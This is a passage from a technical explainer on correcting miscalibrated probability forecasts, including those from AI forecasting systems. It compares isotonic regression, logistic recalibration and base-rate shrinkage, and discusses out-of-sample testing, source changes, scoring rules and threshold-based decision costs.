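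A forecast of exactly 0% has no finite log-odds, so the analyst has to replace it with a small number first, and the corrected forecast depends heavily on that number. With a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of zero, replacing 0% with one in a million gives a corrected forecast of about 1 in 63,000, whereas replacing it with 0.1% gives 0.4%. Murphy's system never submits a probability below 2%, which is far too high for some of its questions, such as whether violence in a country will rise tenfold, because almost none of those events happen.

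### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression, the method behind the CORP plot, can also correct new forecasts. The analyst fits the curve to past forecasts and outcomes, then replaces each new forecast with the height of the curve at that point. Because the method makes no assumption about the shape of the error, it can correct a curve that levels off near zero, which a straight line in log-odds cannot. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) notes that this flexibility makes it more likely to overfit small samples.

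At the low end, isotonic regression can return exactly 0%. Suppose a past record has 500 forecasts below 0.8%, and none of those events happened. The method then changes every new forecast in that range to 0%. But if each event really has a 0.3% chance, there is a 22% chance of seeing none in 500 cases. One or two of the next 500 such events will probably happen despite the 0% forecast, and each one makes the logarithmic score infinite.

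*Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of these methods, describes a common remedy, which is to replace 0 with a small number. The Nasdaq study used 1%, which would be more than three times the correct value for events with a 0.3% chance. The survey also notes that isotonic regression gives the same number to every forecast within a flat stretch. In this example, forecasts of 0.01% and 0.7% both get the same corrected value.

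*Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees* (Vovk, Petej and Fedorova, 2015) proposes a method that avoids the zeros. It fits isotonic regression twice for each new forecast, once as if the event had happened and once as if it had not, which gives two probabilities. For a new forecast lower than all 500 in the example, they are 0 and 1/501, or 0.2%. If the past and new cases are independent draws from the same source, one of the two probabilities is always perfectly calibrated, but nobody can know in advance which. Vovk and colleagues also merge the pair into one number, which loses the guarantee. In their experiments, a version of this merged forecast was consistently more accurate than both Platt scaling and ordinary isotonic regression.

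With enough data, the choice of recalibration method often matters little. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* reports Brier scores of 0.0756 for isotonic regression and 0.0757 for logistic recalibration on 4,974 questions.

### Draw the forecasts towards the right base rate

Analysts sometimes estimate or borrow a slope and leave the intercept at zero, as temperature scaling does. A slope below 1 then moves every forecast towards 50%, but correcting random error requires moving forecasts towards the base rate.

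A forecast of 1% has log-odds of −4.60. With a slope of 0.8, moving it towards 50% multiplies the log-odds by 0.8, which gives −3.68, or 2.5%. Moving it towards a base rate of 10% instead multiplies its distance from the base rate by 0.8. The base rate has log-odds of −2.20, so the distance shrinks from 2.40 to 1.92, and the corrected log-odds are −2.20 − 1.92 = −4.12, or 1.6%.

| Forecast | Drawn towards 50% | Drawn towards 10% | Drawn towards 1% |
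|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.26% | 0.16% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 1.6% | 1% |
| 10% | 15% | 10% | 6.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 39% | 29% |

Pulling forecasts towards 50% overcorrects because it treats the rarity of the events as an error. If the base rate is 10%, a forecast of 10% should stay where it is, but pulling it towards 50% raises it to 15%. The odds end up about 1.55 times too high at every forecast. This factor is 2.5 with a base rate of 1% and 4 with a base rate of 0.1%.

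An analyst who estimates both the intercept and the slope does not have to choose a target, because the outcomes determine it. The estimated line also follows the average true chance, whereas the regression formula gives the median.

The base rate should fit the kind of question. Murphy tried moving the average forecast from several runs towards the market price for questions that had one, towards the base rate of similar questions for others, and towards 50% if neither was available. The base rate of "yes" was 1% for questions about whether a chess player's rating would rise by at least 1%, and 99% for questions about swimming world records. When Murphy fitted the size of this shift to the data, the best result came from leaving the forecasts unchanged.

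### Test the correction on fresh data

After logistic recalibration, the calibration slope on the data used for the fit is always 1, so a good plot of those data is not evidence that the correction will work on new forecasts. The analyst needs to test it on cases that were not used in the fit. When data are scarce, analysts usually split the record into parts, correct each part with a line estimated from the others, and score the results together.

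*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested logistic recalibration in this way. For four models without special training in the task, recalibration cut a measure of calibration error by a factor of 5 to 11 and lowered Brier scores by 0.077 to 0.102. For three models with such training, Brier scores fell by at most 0.007. Discrimination hardly changed for any of the models, as expected, because recalibration keeps the forecasts in the same order.

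Related cases can leak between the fitting and test data. Murphy's 400 question instances came from 355 distinct questions, and many had several outcome dates. Murphy left out one outcome at a time, which kept the other dates for the same question in the fit. Murphy warns that this may make the results too optimistic. Even so, they showed no clear overall gain for the version of the system that used Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model. Earlier trials with Kimi K2.5 had shown small gains.

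Han and Budescu's study of economists shows how much it matters to test a correction on later forecasts. The European Central Bank regularly asks professional forecasters for the probability that inflation, growth and unemployment will fall within various ranges. Han and Budescu applied a correction to these forecasts from 2001 to 2017. It had a slope but no intercept, so it moved forecasts towards or away from an equal probability for each range. Choosing the best slope for each forecast after the outcome was known cut the Brier scores by about half, but no forecaster could have done this in advance.

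They then used the best slope from the most recent forecasts whose outcomes were known.

| Forecast for | Inflation | Growth | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current year | 0.090 → 0.061 | 0.186 → 0.127 | 0.071 → 0.048 |
| Next year | 0.255 → 0.252 | 0.365 → 0.406 | 0.168 → 0.175 |
| Year after next | 0.275 → 0.365 | 0.320 → 0.472 | 0.263 → 0.305 |
| Five or six years ahead | 0.320 → 0.333 | 0.364 → 0.369 | 0.527 → 0.594 |

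For the current year, the correction lowered the Brier score by about a third and improved 79% of the individual forecasts. At longer ranges, it nearly always made the scores worse. One likely reason is that an analyst correcting a five-year forecast has to use a slope from forecasts at least five years old, and the economy and the forecasters may have changed since.

These results provide little information about very low probabilities because the forecasters often gave the outermost ranges a probability of exactly 0%, and the correction leaves a 0% forecast unchanged.

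### When the source changes

A calibration line describes one forecaster on one kind of question, so its intercept becomes wrong if the base rate changes, and its slope becomes wrong if the forecaster's errors shrink. In the earlier example with a base rate of 10%, correcting for random error took a slope of 0.69, which turned a forecast of 1% into 2.1%. If an upgrade to the forecaster halves the error variance, the correct slope is 0.82 and a forecast of 1% should become 1.5%, but the old line still turns it into 2.1%.

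The *AIA Forecaster* report compares corrections fitted to the same collection of questions with corrections fitted to a different one. Without correction, the Brier score was 0.1140.

| Correction | Fitted to the same collection | Fitted to a different collection |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic recalibration | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |

In the first column, each question's correction came from the other questions. Logistic recalibration lost about half of its benefit when the questions changed, and isotonic regression lost nearly all of its benefit. A fixed slope of √3 (about 1.73), taken from earlier research on combining forecasts, scored 0.1076 without fitting.

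A correction that improves one forecaster's forecasts can make another's worse. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) applied Platt scaling to forecasts from a system based on GPT-5.1. The Brier score got 1.68% worse, and the forecasts for related events became less consistent with each other.

The fixed slope of √3 is risky for rare events because it turns a forecast of 1% into about 1 in 2,900. The *AIA Forecaster* report found that most of the improvement came from forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%, so the better average score is not evidence that the correction is right at 1%.

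Dai and colleagues found the same problem in a larger test. They fitted corrections to questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, then applied them to 1,614 later questions from the same sites and to 3,208 questions from Kalshi. They measured calibration error as the average gap between forecast and observed frequency across bins.

| Model and questions | Original error | Logistic recalibration | Isotonic regression |
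|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, same sites | 0.104 | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| Qwen3-32B, same sites | 0.111 | 0.079 | 0.040 |
| Qwen3-32B, Kalshi | 0.097 | 0.148 | 0.141 |

A difference in base rates probably explains much of the failure on Kalshi. On the original sites, the corrected forecasts of each of four quite different models were on the right side of 50% about 83% of the time. That would happen if the forecasts were nearly always below 50% and fewer than one in five events happened. In Nel's set of Kalshi questions, 40% of the events happened, so a correction that had learned to lower forecasts would lower them too far.

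Dai and colleagues' own method held up better, with an error of 0.059 for Qwen3-32B on Kalshi. It uses a small language model that takes both the question and the original forecast as input, so the correction can depend on the kind of question.

Whenever the source changes, the analyst should test the old correction again before relying on it. If it fails and there are few new outcomes, re-estimating only the intercept is a sensible first step because it needs the least data.

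### Correcting an adviser does not correct the person advised

Many people use a forecast as advice and then form their own judgement. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) tested how an adviser's calibration affects people's later judgements. 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancer. They practised with feedback, then saw an AI's prediction after each judgement, and finally judged new images without help.

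The AI was correct about 94% of the time, but its probabilities were too moderate for that level of accuracy. One group saw these probabilities, another saw recalibrated ones that were close to 0% or 100% much more often, and a third saw only the AI's yes-or-no predictions.

All three groups' forecasts were far too extreme at first, with calibration slopes of about 0.28. The slope rose to 0.55 for the group that saw the original probabilities and hardly changed for the others. By the fitted lines, when this group gave an image a 1% chance of cancer, the image showed cancer about 23% of the time before and 7.5% of the time afterwards. The group mostly learned to be less certain, and did not become better than the other groups at telling the cells apart.

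Recalibrating the AI made its probabilities more accurate but removed the example that had helped people. The experiment tested people only shortly afterwards, so their improvement may not last. Half of the images showed cancer, so moving judgements towards 50% was the right correction. In a clinic where one sample in a hundred shows cancer, the same habit could make low probabilities too high.

### Choose a score that notices low probabilities

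Suppose a correction changes a forecast from 1% to 3%, and 3% is the true frequency. The expected Brier score improves by (0.03 − 0.01)², or only 0.0004. The expected logarithmic score improves by

0.03 × ln(0.03/0.01) + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) = 0.013

In a record that also contains forecasts near 50%, random variation in their scores can easily hide an improvement of 0.0004.

The Brier score also treats errors of the same size in either direction as equally bad, as *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) points out. If the true chance is 2%, forecasts of 1% and 3% get the same expected Brier score, but the logarithmic score penalizes the error in the 1% forecast twice as much. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) shows that when the true chance of an earthquake is 0.1%, the Brier score ranks a forecast of 0% above any forecast higher than 0.2%. *The problem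 with the Brier score* advises against using the score to calibrate forecasts because it encourages very small or zero probabilities.

The Brier score doesn't reward dishonesty, since the true probability still gets the best expected score. The Brier and logarithmic scores differ in how much weight they give to different decisions. Suppose taking a precaution is worthwhile whenever the chance of an event is above some threshold t. A forecast of 1% for an event with a 3% chance leads to a wrong decision only if t is between 1% and 3%. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) explains that the Brier score averages the cost of wrong decisions evenly over all thresholds from 0% to 100%. Only 2% of thresholds lie between 1% and 3%, so the error barely affects the score. The logarithmic score gives each threshold a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), which makes a threshold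 of 2% count about 13 times as much as a threshold of 50%.

### Work out what the correction changes

If the analyst knows what decision the forecast is for, the best test uses that decision's threshold. Suppose a shop can put up a flood barrier for $2,000, and a flood without it costs $100,000. If the chance of a flood is p, going without the barrier costs p × $100,000 on average, so the barrier is worthwhile if p is above 2,000/100,000, or 2%.

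The shop does nothing when the forecast is 1%, but puts up the barrier when the forecast is corrected to 3%. About 30 floods occur over 1,000 such occasions, so doing nothing costs about $3 million, while putting up the barrier every time costs $2 million. The correction saves a third of the cost, although it improves the Brier score by only 0.0004.

Correcting the forecast saves money only if the correction moves it across the threshold. If the barrier cost $5,000, the threshold would be 5%, and the shop would do nothing whether the forecast was 1% or 3%. The threshold also rises if the precaution is less effective. A $2,000 barrier that stopped only half of the floods would be worthwhile only above 4%.

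When different users have different thresholds, a decision curve shows the benefit at each one. Doctors use these curves to compare models that predict illness. At a threshold t, the usual measure is

net benefit = share of cases treated that have the event − share treated that do not × t/(1 − t)

where both shares are out of all cases. For the shop, the corrected forecast has a net benefit of 0.03 − 0.97 × 0.02/0.98 = 0.010, and the original forecast has a net benefit of 0 because the shop never acts on it. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) compares these curves with Brier curves, which plot the loss at each threshold, and finds that both pick the same model at any given threshold.

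Moving a forecast towards the wrong base rate can cost money in the same way. In the example with a slope of 0.8 and a base rate of 10%, the right correction raises 1% to 1.6%. The shop should then go without the $2,000 barrier, because going without it costs about $1,600 on average. Moving the forecast towards 50% instead raises it to 2.5%, so the shop puts up the barrier and spends about 25% more than it needs to.
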